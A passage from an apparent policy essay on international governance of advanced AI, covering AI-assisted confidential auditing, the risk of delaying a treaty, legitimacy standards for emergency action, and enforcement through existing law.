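Another of its designs would help control the inspectors. An AI would compare an institution's internal records with its public claims and send serious inconsistencies to a human overseer, without giving anyone the full records. The institution could submit more evidence before anyone accused it in public. An AI agency could submit its own inspection logs to such a system, which might detect new queries about newspapers.

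The confidential tools are harder to defend, but verification needs them most. One possible safeguard is to keep the data secret but publish who hired the AI auditor and which questions it answered. This would expose companies that asked whether either had sold below their agreed price, while governments could still openly ask whether a cluster had exceeded a training limit. But it would restrain only organisations that use a reputable service, because criminals could run a downloadable model on their own computers.

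Companies probably won't build the safer versions first. Forethought expects businesses to pay for faster negotiation and arbitration, while confidential monitoring and public oversight cost a lot to develop and their benefits are spread widely. It therefore wants governments and philanthropists to fund them. This case for action is reasonable but rests more on judgement than on evidence, and Forethought says it has seen no convincing analysis of which versions are best.

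### Legitimacy takes time

A broad treaty may arrive too late. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticised the September declaration on these grounds, saying that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on.

The risk of waiting depends on how dangerous unrestrained development is. Suppose it carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, and that a US-China deal takes 12 months and a broad treaty takes 60. The chance of catastrophe before the limits begin is 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11% for the deal and 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45% for the treaty. If the monthly risk is 0.1%, the figures are 1.2% and 5.8%. At the higher monthly risk, it would be hard to justify asking people to wait four more years for a better procedure.

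But the same arithmetic would favour letting a company disable its rivals' chips next week, provided the act worked and did no great harm itself. The company would be judging both the danger and its own trustworthiness, and it would have a stake in both judgments. Urgency can excuse a shorter procedure, but it also makes errors and abuse more likely, so it is more important that someone else checks the decision.

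Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution with the alternatives that are actually available. By that standard, a two-power agreement could be acceptable for a while if it prevented a catastrophe and nobody could arrange anything broader in time. In an earlier paper on preventive war (2004), they proposed that a state present its evidence to other states before using force, let an impartial body review the action afterwards, and face a penalty if its claims prove false. Governments could apply the same rules to emergency action against an AI project.

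A two-power agreement could also expire after, say, three years unless a certain number of other states had joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. States without nuclear weapons used that decision to win a commitment to finish a nuclear test ban by 1996, but they lost their leverage when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. A series of shorter extensions would have preserved that leverage, though the treaty could have ended at each renewal.

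Spielkamp proposes enforcing existing laws, including European AI rules and laws against computer hacking, and threatening company executives with prison or fines in the billions. American and European authorities could do this without a new treaty, and the companies could defend themselves in ordinary courts. But this would not restrain Chinese companies that operate only in China, and existing law wouldn't necessarily stop a company from training a more dangerous model.
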